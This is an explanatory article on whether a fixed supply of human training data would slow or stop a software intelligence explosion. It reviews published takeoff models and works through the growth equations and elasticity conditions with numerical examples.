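# Limited human data as a brake on a software intelligence explosion

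## What is a software intelligence explosion, and where does human data enter it?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software, and so themselves, while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly constant. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson named the software-only version in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), to distinguish it from scenarios in which AI must also design and manufacture better chips. The distinction matters because software gains can take effect sooner. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues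 (2026) point out that hardware gains usually require years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use a better model in its own research almost at once.

The loop starts when a company with a fixed number of chips uses some of them to run AI systems that do its researchers' work. These systems propose changes to the training method, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. Some of the changes improve the software, so the company can run more AI researchers on the same chips or train more capable ones. This larger or more capable workforce then looks for the next improvement.

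The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write). A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's models could do the work of 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

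However, the easiest improvements come first. Eth and Davidson illustrate the effect with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings require 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second requires 3 papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half, and each later doubling is faster still. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only in the first, where the number of papers needed per doubling grows faster than the number of researchers.

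### Software progress and effective compute

Software progress means reaching the same capability with less training compute (the total computation used to train a model), through better algorithms or better data. Suppose that training a model to some level of skill took 1,000 units of compute last year and takes 100 this year, a tenfold efficiency gain. A company with the same 1,000 units' worth of chips as last year can now train a model that would have needed 10,000 units under the old methods. Researchers call those 10,000 units the company's effective compute, which is its physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

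In a 2026 post for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho also gives tenfold a year as his personal best guess at the real pace, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The rate is slower on a narrower measure, the compute needed to match the older model GPT-2 at predicting text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that this compute fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

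The definition includes "or better data", and Eth and Davidson count techniques for obtaining high-quality data as software, alongside model architectures and training algorithms. So if a company pays mathematicians to write out careful solutions that let it train a better model on the same compute, it has made software progress. Some of the historical progress that forecasters extrapolate into an explosion may therefore have come from people supplying better data.

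### The growth equation

Most formal treatments borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe how economies produce ideas. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it reads:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ describes how the speed of progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. Ord takes it to be at most 1, because people duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The higher the exponent β, the faster ideas get harder to find as A rises.

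With a fixed human workforce and a positive β, growth in A slows down. Automation changes L. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour equals the compute available to run them, C, multiplied by their efficiency, A. Putting L = C × A into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A turns this into a growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Since C is constant, only A changes on the right-hand side, so the sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate changes. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises, and progress slows, though it may be fast at first.

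The same condition is more often written with a ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to software research. In words, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The connection is short. For A to grow at a steady rate, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so the growth rate of A must be λ/β times the growth rate of L. Steady software progress therefore needs labour to grow at 1/r times the pace of software. In an automated lab labour grows at the full pace of software, because better software *is* more labour. When r exceeds 1 the lab has more labour than steady progress requires, and it speeds up. The two cases of the toy model correspond to an r of about 0.63 and about 1.7. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The threshold is again 1, but the numbers are not interchangeable.)

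Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates that Ho and Parker Whitfill drew from three subfields of AI research. With these values, λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its starting speed after about 17 months.

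These figures are more an illustration than a forecast. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the researchers more than doubles the output, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's reading of the exponent. The 90% range for r extends below 1 in two of the three subfields. Eth and Davidson estimate r at 1 to 4 from historical evidence, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more hardware for experiments and those in a software-only explosion would not. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive but the possibility plausible enough to prepare for. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. By their rough calibration, a self-sustaining loop would require each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since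 coding agents appeared, the figure has been closer to 9%, though it is rising.

The equation has no term for data, which Chan and colleagues leave out for simplicity, along with limits on compute. A also stands for two kinds of efficiency. The step L = C × A fits best when A measures how efficiently a finished model runs, while existing estimates of r are based on how efficiently a model trains. A company can often make a finished model run more efficiently without much new data, but a shortage of human data would make it harder to train a better one.

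### Where people come into training

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives a fairly full inventory of what goes into a current model, Claude Opus 5. Most of it is text and code for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict what comes next. Anthropic lists public web archives, its own web crawl, code and datasets from sites such as GitHub, licensed and privately obtained collections, and physical texts. It puts the total at more than 10 trillion tokens but doesn't break that down by source.

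After pretraining, people contribute more deliberately, by writing demonstrations that show a model how to carry out a task and by rating one answer as better than another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes workers hired through outside platforms to select preferred answers and to probe the models for failures. Demonstrations increasingly come from specialists. Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples.

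People also build reinforcement learning environments, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and learns from it. The startup Mechanize makes them from real software systems. The model produces its own attempts, so nobody has to write out the answer, but someone still has to choose the task, supply the original program and decide what counts as success.

The last source is people's use of AI models. Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and may add data from its employees' work with unreleased models. The employee data is small compared with the web, but it comes from people doing AI research, which is the work the loop has to automate.

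Much of the rest is synthetic data, which an AI system has written or transformed. This makes it harder to measure how much a model depends on human data, because the systems that produced the synthetic data learned from human text.

### What "fixed supply" can mean

People who say that human data is limited may have any of three limits in mind, and the limits do not behave alike.

One source of human data is the finite stock of existing text. Training on a text does not use it up, so a lab can run a thousand experiments on the same corpus. But models have improved partly because each new generation has trained on more text. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028.

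Another is the slow flow of new expert work. More spending can increase this flow, and Ho, in the Epoch AI newsletter, puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. But an expert's working day stays the same length however fast the AI systems work. In the example above, where a year's worth of progress takes five weeks, the same experts would deliver five weeks of demonstrations for that progress instead of fifty-two. That is about nine-tenths less data for the same progress, even though the experts' weekly output hasn't changed.

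Human data is also limited in quality by what people can do. Davidson calls this limit the "human-quality ceiling", meaning the best data that a company can readily get from human experts and from things that humans have built. A good undergraduate's solution is below the ceiling, and a future superintelligence's would be above it. Davidson admits that the concept is vague, but it identifies a limit that a company couldn't raise by collecting more existing data or hiring more experts of the same ability.

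Davidson's Forethought essay also sorts shortages by what the missing data would have taught, a division he credits to Herbie Bradley. A shortage of *quantity* means the company needs more of a kind of data it already has, such as more encyclopaedia articles or more coding tasks of the same difficulty. A shortage of *quality* means the data shows the right skills, but done less well than they could be. A shortage of *coverage* means the data does not show some skills at all. Davidson's example is a collection of finished spreadsheets with no record of how anyone built them.

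Coverage is the easiest of these to underrate, because a company can have a lot of data that still leaves out important activities. There is a vast amount of published code, but far less data showing how a good researcher decides which experiment is worth running. More code, or cleaner code, would not fill that gap. Somebody has to record the missing activity, or an AI system has to work it out. Gaps in coverage are therefore mostly a problem with the slow flow of new work, while the finite stock of text is mainly a problem of quantity.

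### What is in dispute

Almost everyone accepts that today's models depend on human data, but there are four candidate answers to how its limits would affect the loop. First, they might keep the loop from starting, if automating AI research requires years of recordings of researchers at work. Davidson thinks a significant delay of this kind is possible. Second, they might slow a loop that has already started. Davidson expects this too, but would be surprised if it more than doubled the time the explosion takes. Third, they might stop the acceleration by pushing r in the equation below 1, so that each doubling takes longer than the last. Davidson argues that they will not. Cunningham and colleagues leave the possibility open. They list a lack of high-quality data among the bottlenecks that could weaken the loop, but also give the counter-argument that most past progress in algorithms has worked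 as if it multiplied the data available. Fourth, the limits might only confine the results to some fields. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, while its ability at most other economically valuable work lags for lack of data. Chan and colleagues give biology as a field where advances might have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

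## How do existing takeoff models treat data?

Takeoff models estimate how quickly AI would improve as it approached and then passed human ability. Most have no variable for training data. Some modellers leave data out, while others count it as part of software, so that automated researchers improve data in the same way as they improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues instead make data a separate input. Each choice builds in an assumption about how easily an automated lab could get better data.

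### Models that leave data out

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) mainly measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. He splits hardware and software research into many tasks and assumes that AI can do more of them as its effective compute rises. This speeds up research, which raises effective compute further. With Davidson's original settings, the model reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a person can, in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updated inputs give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson acknowledges that the model does not include data or training environments as inputs. In the model, AI with enough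 effective compute can automate a task even if no one has data showing how to do it.

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) puts a similar mechanism inside a model of the world economy. Investment pays for chips and for hardware and software research, which together raise effective compute. More effective compute automates more tasks, automation raises economic output, and some of that output is reinvested in AI. Users can change the settings and see the effect on growth, investment and automation. With the median settings, AGI arrives in 2034. The growth of software efficiency depends only on its current level, research spending and an upper limit on how good software can get.

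Erdil and colleagues list the model's omission of data production as a limitation and warn that it could make the predicted automation dates too early, especially for tasks that AI can learn only through physical experiments. They suggest adding data as a complement to compute, so that a company could no longer make up for a shortage of data just by training with more compute, as it can in the current model.

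Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the rate at which algorithms improve using two inputs, research labour and the compute used for experiments. Whether an explosion can happen depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, which measures how easily a lab can replace one with the other. If it is above 1, extra AI researchers can make up for scarce chips, for example by designing better experiments, and an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, as in the growth equation above. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits useful research however many AI researchers the lab runs. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

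Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much the companies shifted from staff towards compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate was 2.58, well above 1. They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, because experiments may need to grow along with the largest models. This lowered the estimate to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions depending on how compute is measured. Whitfill and Wu give no date or probability for an explosion.

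Training data does not appear in their equation, but it raises a similar question. An expert's worked solution might stay useful as models improve, or each generation of models might need harder solutions from rarer experts. In the second case, data would be much more likely to hold back progress, just as compute is when every useful experiment has to be near the frontier.

### Models that count data as software

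Eth and Davidson's March 2025 model is based on the returns r. They estimate a 30% to 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion if hardware stays fixed once AI can do all AI research, and if people do not intervene. They give no date for it. They examine two obstacles at length, the fixed supply of compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model, but not a shortage of data.

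Their account treats data in two ways. Techniques for getting high-quality data count as software, so automated researchers can work on them. More data of the same kind is grouped with compute, as they attribute progress partly to using "more computational power (and more data)". Compute stays fixed in the explosion they describe, but they do not say whether the amount of data does too. One of their footnotes suggests it would have to grow. The footnote applies a rule from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, under which a 1,000-fold gain in training efficiency calls for a model about 32 times as large, trained on about 32 times as much data. A lab might need much less data if the gain came from learning more from each token. Their takeoff model does not distinguish between these cases.

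Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, extended this work in August 2025. They start from the point at which a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Software, S, then grows as follows:

dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

This is the earlier growth equation with a second research input. L is cognitive labour, which rises in proportion to software, and C is the compute available for experiments, which stays constant. The exponent α is the weight on labour, and a, b, c and the d in the last line are constants. Because only labour grows, the returns to software research become r = λα/β. With the median values of 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, r is 1.2.

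Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with parameter values drawn from wide ranges. In about 60% of them, more than three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years' worth did. These simulations forecast the speed of progress after full automation, so they don't give calendar dates.

In this model, "software" explicitly includes data, and an AI system that writes synthetic data is treated the same as one that designs a new algorithm. Davidson and Houlden suggest treating synthetic data as a way of getting more capability from the same compute. This assumes that extra AI labour improves data about as readily as it improves everything else in software. That is plausible for filtering web pages, but less plausible for recording how an experienced biologist chooses experiments, if the only way to get such a record is to watch the biologist at work.

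Better data also accounts for much of the progress that Davidson and Houlden think is possible. They estimate how much more efficiently a system could learn than a human brain does, and list three gains from data. More data would improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000, more relevant data by 3 to 10, and higher-quality data by 3 to 300. The combined gain is a factor of 90 at the low end and 300 million at the high end. That is at least half of all the gains they list beyond human learning, counted in factors of ten, before they trim the top of the range in case some gains overlap. The gain from quality includes AI-made demonstrations of "significantly superhuman performance", which would have to exceed the human-quality ceiling.

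If an automated lab could not get such data, software would have less room to improve. In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1, which ends the acceleration, after one-sixth of the available doublings. The median limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, which Davidson and Houlden convert into 44 doublings, so acceleration lasts for about seven. Removing all three data gains would lower the limit to roughly 8 orders of magnitude and leave about five doublings of acceleration. This calculation is crude, and removing every gain from data is surely too harsh, but a data shortage could end the acceleration early in this model even if r started at the same value.

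A more recent model, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two kinds of progress that r combines, which are the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it produces per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion, which occurs in 49% of the simulations. The inputs are a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of compute for running AI systems. The model has no separate variable for data, but Tadepalli gives the removal of duplicated text from web data as an example of an easy gain that AI research has already used up. Cleaning data is thus an idea that researchers find once, much like a better algorithm, and the equations don't cover data that somebody has to keep producing.

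In July 2026 Davidson and Houlden, with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, published a broader model of innovation networks, in which progress in one field speeds up research in others. Tadepalli describes it as a feedback loop through the whole economy, with AI as one sector. According to Chan and colleagues, the model shows that fast enough automation of both hardware and software research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks stayed hard to automate. Neither description includes data as an input.

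### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model forecasts how far AI will automate and speed up AI software research, and when. It starts from the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The forecasters guess how long those tasks would have to be before AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. They then adjust the trend for changes in compute and labour, and for AI's own contribution to research.

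Once AI has automated coding, the most important variable is "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. In the fastest scenarios, better taste alone makes each doubling of capability quicker than the last. This happens if AI's taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In other simulations, this acceleration stops and further progress has to wait for more compute.

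The forecasters list data among the inputs whose growth may slow, but they do not model it separately. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, explains that the model implicitly assumes data improves in proportion to algorithms. If automation made algorithms improve ten times as fast, data would too. This is close to counting data as software and has the same weakness. The assumption might hold for data that AI systems can write and check themselves, but not for data from human experts, who would not start working ten times as fast.

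Lifland thinks data could be either more or less of a bottleneck than this, and guesses that modelling it would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where synthetic data is not good enough. With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for fully automated coding is late 2030. Lifland's own median, after allowing for factors outside the model, is mid-2032. The two main reasons for the later date are unknown mistakes in the model and possible data bottlenecks. Lifland does not say how much each contributes, so the whole year and a half should not be attributed to scarce data.

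The adjustment also applies to the wait before AI automates coding, not to the speed of progress afterwards. In the model, superintelligence has a 26% chance of following automated coding within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raises these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because AI would also speed up hardware production and the wider economy, and because a lab with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs less compute. Lifland believes that unknown limitations would slow takeoff too, but that these considerations outweigh them. The adjustment therefore supports the idea that data could delay the start of the loop, but it is much weaker evidence on whether data would slow a loop that was already running.

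Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the model, regards poor data efficiency as one of the two most plausible limitations of current AI, alongside its weak ability to keep learning after training. But he is not sure that AI has to overcome either one before it can greatly accelerate AI research. Much larger versions of today's systems, trained on far more varied reinforcement learning environments, might be enough. Somebody would still have to build those environments, and the model does not account for that work separately.

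### Are there good reasons to leave data out?

Erdil and colleagues argue that few things predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better software. They cite scaling laws, but these formulas predict a model's performance from the amount of data it trains on as well as its size. Compute has been a good guide to performance partly because companies could usually find more text when they bought more chips, so we can't infer from that record what will happen when the text runs out.

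Davidson and Houlden rely on the same trend when they estimate r. They start from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for image recognition, then double it, because a company can use more efficient training to build a more capable model as well as a cheaper one. They then adjust the estimate up for improvements made after pretraining and down for fixed hardware and diminishing returns, which brings it to 1.2. The doubling assumes that extra effective compute will keep improving models as much as it has in the past. Davidson and Houlden concede that this is arguably too generous, since companies may now have to spend a lot of compute on generating good data.

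If scarce data reduced that factor from 2 to 1.6 and everything else stayed the same, the median estimate would fall from 1.2 to about 0.96, and progress would slow down rather than speed up. The 1.6 figure is arbitrary, and better learning algorithms could raise the factor instead. But 1.2 is close enough to the threshold of 1 that a modest effect from scarce data could change the result.

Another reason is that the relevant quantities are hard to measure, as Eth and Davidson say of software progress in general. Researchers can work out how much less compute it takes to match an old model's score, but it is much harder to measure the improvement from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by training the model to hold helpful conversations. Records of inputs are also poor. Lacking anything better, Whitfill and Wu took the ratio of research compute to training compute from one press report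 about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. A similar study of data would need records of what each company bought, what it paid and how much its models improved as a result.

This explains why there is no reliable estimate, but it does not justify leaving data out. Davidson and Houlden include a limit on software, which they admit involves a good deal of guesswork, and a penalty for running many researchers in parallel, for which they know of no good evidence. They could have treated data the same way, using a wide range of guesses. Leaving it out amounts to a very confident guess that it has no effect. Better evidence may have to come from the companies, and Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring them to report how far data is holding back their progress.

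The last reason is simplicity. Erdil and colleagues note that a data input would complicate their model, which already includes investment, chips, automation and economic growth. Davidson and Houlden say that, as far as they can tell, ignoring how AI systems would improve software does not bias their results in either direction. That defence would be fair if data and algorithms had always improved together and continued to do so, but an automated lab would run short of human examples to learn from at about the time it overtook human researchers, which is when these models are supposed to apply. A modeller who gives data its own term has to estimate how fast data can grow and how much progress depends on it. Both estimates would be rough, but other people could dispute them.

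## What does a fixed data supply do to the feedback loop mathematically?

Cunningham and colleagues give data a separate term in their model, which shows where a shortage would affect the loop. The model has three main quantities: A, C and D. A is algorithmic efficiency, which here means only how efficiently an AI model trains. C is the capability of the AI models the lab trains (in the growth equation above, C stood for compute). D is data. Algorithms, data and training compute together produce capability, and more capable AI models help to find better algorithms. Ȧ, read "A-dot", is the rate at which A rises, written earlier as dA/dt.

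Elasticities describe the strength of each link. ε(C,A), for example, is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. A rise in A affects later progress in two ways. It makes further discoveries easier or harder to find, which is ε(Ȧ,A). It also gives the lab more capable AI researchers, and the strength of that route is the product of its two links, ε(Ȧ,C) and ε(C,A). Progress accelerates, with no growth in outside inputs, if

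ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) · ε(C,A) > 1

If the sum is below 1, A keeps rising but its growth rate falls. The condition λ > β from the growth equation is a special case where the direct effect is 1 − β and the effect through AI labour is λ.

D does not appear in the condition, so a data shortage matters only if it changes one of the elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues describe bottlenecks in general as weakening the link from capability to research. In their diagram, though, data feeds into capability, so a shortage would first weaken ε(C,A), and better algorithms would improve models less. How much less depends on how algorithms and data combine, and they do not commit to a formula for that. They also leave the distinction between data quality and data quantity to future work.

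The three formulas below give very different answers. Their numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. In all three, ε(Ȧ,A) is 0.4, ε(Ȧ,C) is 0.9 and training compute is constant.

### If algorithms can partly make up for data

Suppose that capability is

C = A^0.6 · D^0.4

The exponents are the elasticities, so a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.6%, and 1% more data raises it by 0.4%. With D fixed, the sum is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.94. Capability has no ceiling in this case, and the lab can always compensate for missing data with better algorithms. But the growth rate of A falls by about 4% each time A doubles, so there is no explosion.

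A forecaster might look back at a period when each 1% rise in A came with a 0.5% rise in data, D. The extra data added another 0.2% to capability, so models improved by 0.8% in total. A forecaster who credited all of this to algorithms would put ε(C,A) at 0.8 and the sum at 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12. They would then predict that after ten more doublings of A, the growth rate would be 2.3 times as high as at the start. With data fixed, it would be about a third lower than at the start.

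This mistake is easy to make because researchers can rarely observe algorithmic progress directly. As Cunningham and colleagues explain in an appendix, researchers usually measure how much capability has improved and subtract the part that extra compute explains. They attribute the rest to better algorithms, including any effect of more or better data. Economists measure productivity growth in much the same way.

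A slowly growing supply gives a result in between. If D rises by 10% a year whatever the AI systems do, the growth rate of A eventually settles at 60% a year. At that pace, the boost from new data (0.9 × 0.4 × 10%) offsets the drag from the sum being 0.06 short of 1 (0.06 × 60%). Software then improves six times as fast as the data supply grows, but its growth rate doesn't rise unless the data supply's growth rate does.

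### If algorithms and data are complements

A simple formula in which the scarcer of the two limits capability is

C = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/D)

The equation works like a job with two stages, where better algorithms shorten only one. Cunningham and colleagues use an equation of the same form for a case where the compute needed by two algorithms adds up and AI can improve only one of them. With D fixed at 1, the data stage never gets shorter, so C cannot exceed 2 however good the algorithms become.

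| A | C | ε(C,A) | Sum in the acceleration condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

The loop accelerates while data is plentiful relative to algorithms, until A reaches half of D. After that, A can keep rising indefinitely, but its growth rate keeps falling and the models hardly improve.

A lab that measured the sum at the top of the table would find a loop strong enough to sustain itself, but could not tell from that one figure that the loop would soon weaken. Ord makes the general point that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may be quite different beyond that range. An elasticity above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but it also matters whether the elasticity has been falling.

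How high the ceiling is matters as much as whether it exists. In this formula the ceiling is always twice D. If D were 1,000 and A started at 1, the loop would accelerate until A had grown about 500-fold, or almost nine doublings, before the data shortage stopped the acceleration. So even if data is a complement to algorithms, an explosion would not necessarily end early. That also depends on how much of the existing data today's algorithms leave unused.

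Tadepalli's model shows a similar pattern, with research tasks as the complements. The baseline returns are 3.45 for the share of tasks that AI can do and 1.07 for efficiency. Only the lower return matters in the long run, so even much faster progress on the share of tasks would not compensate for slow progress on efficiency. If data were added to this model as another complement and its supply were completely fixed, its return would be zero, and acceleration would eventually end regardless of the other two returns.

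An argument from information theory also supports a limit of this kind. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports Zenil's result that language models training on their own output cannot improve without bound unless they keep receiving outside information or the system also builds explicit symbolic models. The limit could still be very high, and the result does not establish how much an automated lab could achieve before reaching it.

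### If better algorithms stretch the data

Data-augmenting progress is software progress that acts as if it multiplied the amount of data. If a new training method lets a model learn as much from one textbook as it used to learn from two, the lab has in effect doubled its stock of textbooks. To represent this, A multiplies D in the formula for complements:

C = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/(A · D))

When D = 1, this simplifies to C = A, so the ceiling disappears and ε(C,A) stays at 1. The sum is then 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. The loop accelerates indefinitely even though data is as scarce as before and still a complement. This is why Cunningham and colleagues treat past data-augmenting progress as a reason to think data will not become a bottleneck.

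The result depends on algorithms stretching data as fast as they save compute, which they might not do. Suppose they stretch it only by the square root of A, so that a hundredfold gain in efficiency makes the data go ten times as far. There is still no ceiling. The sum is 1.08 at A = 1, so the loop accelerates at first, but as data becomes the scarcer input, ε(C,A) falls towards 0.5 and the sum towards 0.85. With these numbers, lasting acceleration requires each 1% rise in A to make the data go at least 0.67% further. Evidence that some software progress has been data-augmenting is therefore not enough without an estimate of how quickly it stretches data relative to how quickly it saves compute.

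### Buying more data

A company with better AI can sell more of it and spend the proceeds on data. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop in a later version of their model, where Y stands for economic output or, on a smaller scale, for one company's revenue. Their full condition includes spending on chips. With hardware fixed, those terms drop out, which leaves

ε(Ȧ,C) · ε(C,A) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A)) + ε(Y,C) · ε(C,D) > 1

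The first term is the original loop, rearranged. The second is the loop from capability to revenue to data and back to capability. In the example where algorithms partly make up for data, the first term is 0.9 and ε(C,D) is 0.4, so the loop sustains itself again if a 1% gain in capability raises revenue by more than 0.25%. That doesn't seem demanding for a company whose product is the model.

This condition, however, generously assumes that new data arrives in proportion to revenue. A company that doubles its budget for a niche speciality may mostly bid up the wages of the same few experts. If a 1% larger budget brought in only 0.25% more data, revenue would have to rise by more than 1% for each 1% gain in capability. The condition also leaves out how long it takes to turn money into usable data. Cunningham and colleagues exclude the economic loops from their main calibration partly because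 the larger ones will be slower. They also found very few estimates of what labs spend on data, and suggest that labs publish the figures or that researchers piece them together from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

AI can also gather data by doing work. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which every task produces data as a by-product. The data makes AI more productive at that task, and sometimes at similar ones, which makes it worth automating more tasks. Data never wears out in this model, but each addition helps less than the last. When the stock of capital is fixed, automation can be quick at first but is slow in the long run. The share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. When the economy can reinvest in more capital, the same data loop produces explosive growth.

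The version with fixed capital more closely matches a software intelligence explosion. It suggests that data from deployment alone would not keep progress accelerating. The comparison is only partial, though, because Farboodi and colleagues leave out researchers who improve the algorithms, and better algorithms drive a software explosion.

### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

For their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and the compute used for experiments into one measure of research effort, R. The condition then becomes a product of three numbers:

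return to research × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each been roughly tripling every year, which makes the ratio 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Models trained with ten times the compute score about 15 points higher in their comparison, which is an elasticity of 6.5 on the scale they use. They assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as an equal gain in compute.

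The remaining term is ε(R,C), the extra research effort that a lab gets from one more point of capability. They have almost no direct evidence about it, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The result is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each point would have to make research about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The estimate of the actual figure starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying the three numbers gives a loop with just under 60% of the strength it would need.

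The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from engineers' own estimates. But the average over 16 points may understate the current value, because newer models seem to add more to research productivity per point than older ones did. Cunningham and Whitfill (METR note, 2026) describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any bottleneck, including data, overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

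The calibration has no term for data, which probably makes the threshold look easier to reach than it is. The elasticity of 6.5 comes from models that had more training data as well as more compute. If, say, a quarter of the improvement was due to data, the elasticity for compute alone would be about 4.9, and each point would have to make research 20% more productive. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency may also include gains from data. Nobody has measured either share, so the size of this correction is much less certain than its direction.

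### Does a constant handicap end the acceleration?

In the Forethought essay, Davidson accepts that AI research will get harder once AI systems can no longer learn from people who are better than they are, but he argues that this makes every later step harder by about the same amount. In a footnote to the version in Forethought's newsletter, he gives an example in which it would take four months to get from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. A data bottleneck might stretch these periods to six months and one and a half months, but the second would still be a quarter of the first.

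A data shortage that slows every step by the same proportion delays a software intelligence explosion but does not stop it from accelerating. Suppose three successive doublings of software efficiency would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months with no data shortage. If the shortage makes each doubling take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months. Each doubling still takes two-thirds as long as the one before, and the whole explosion takes one and a half times as long. In the growth equation, a constant handicap lowers δ, the productivity of each researcher, which does not affect whether λ exceeds β.

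Now suppose the first step has no handicap, but the multiplier grows by half at each step after that. The multipliers are 1, 1.5 and 2.25, and all three steps take 12 months. Software still improves exponentially, but its growth rate no longer rises. If the multiplier grew any faster, each step would take longer than the last.

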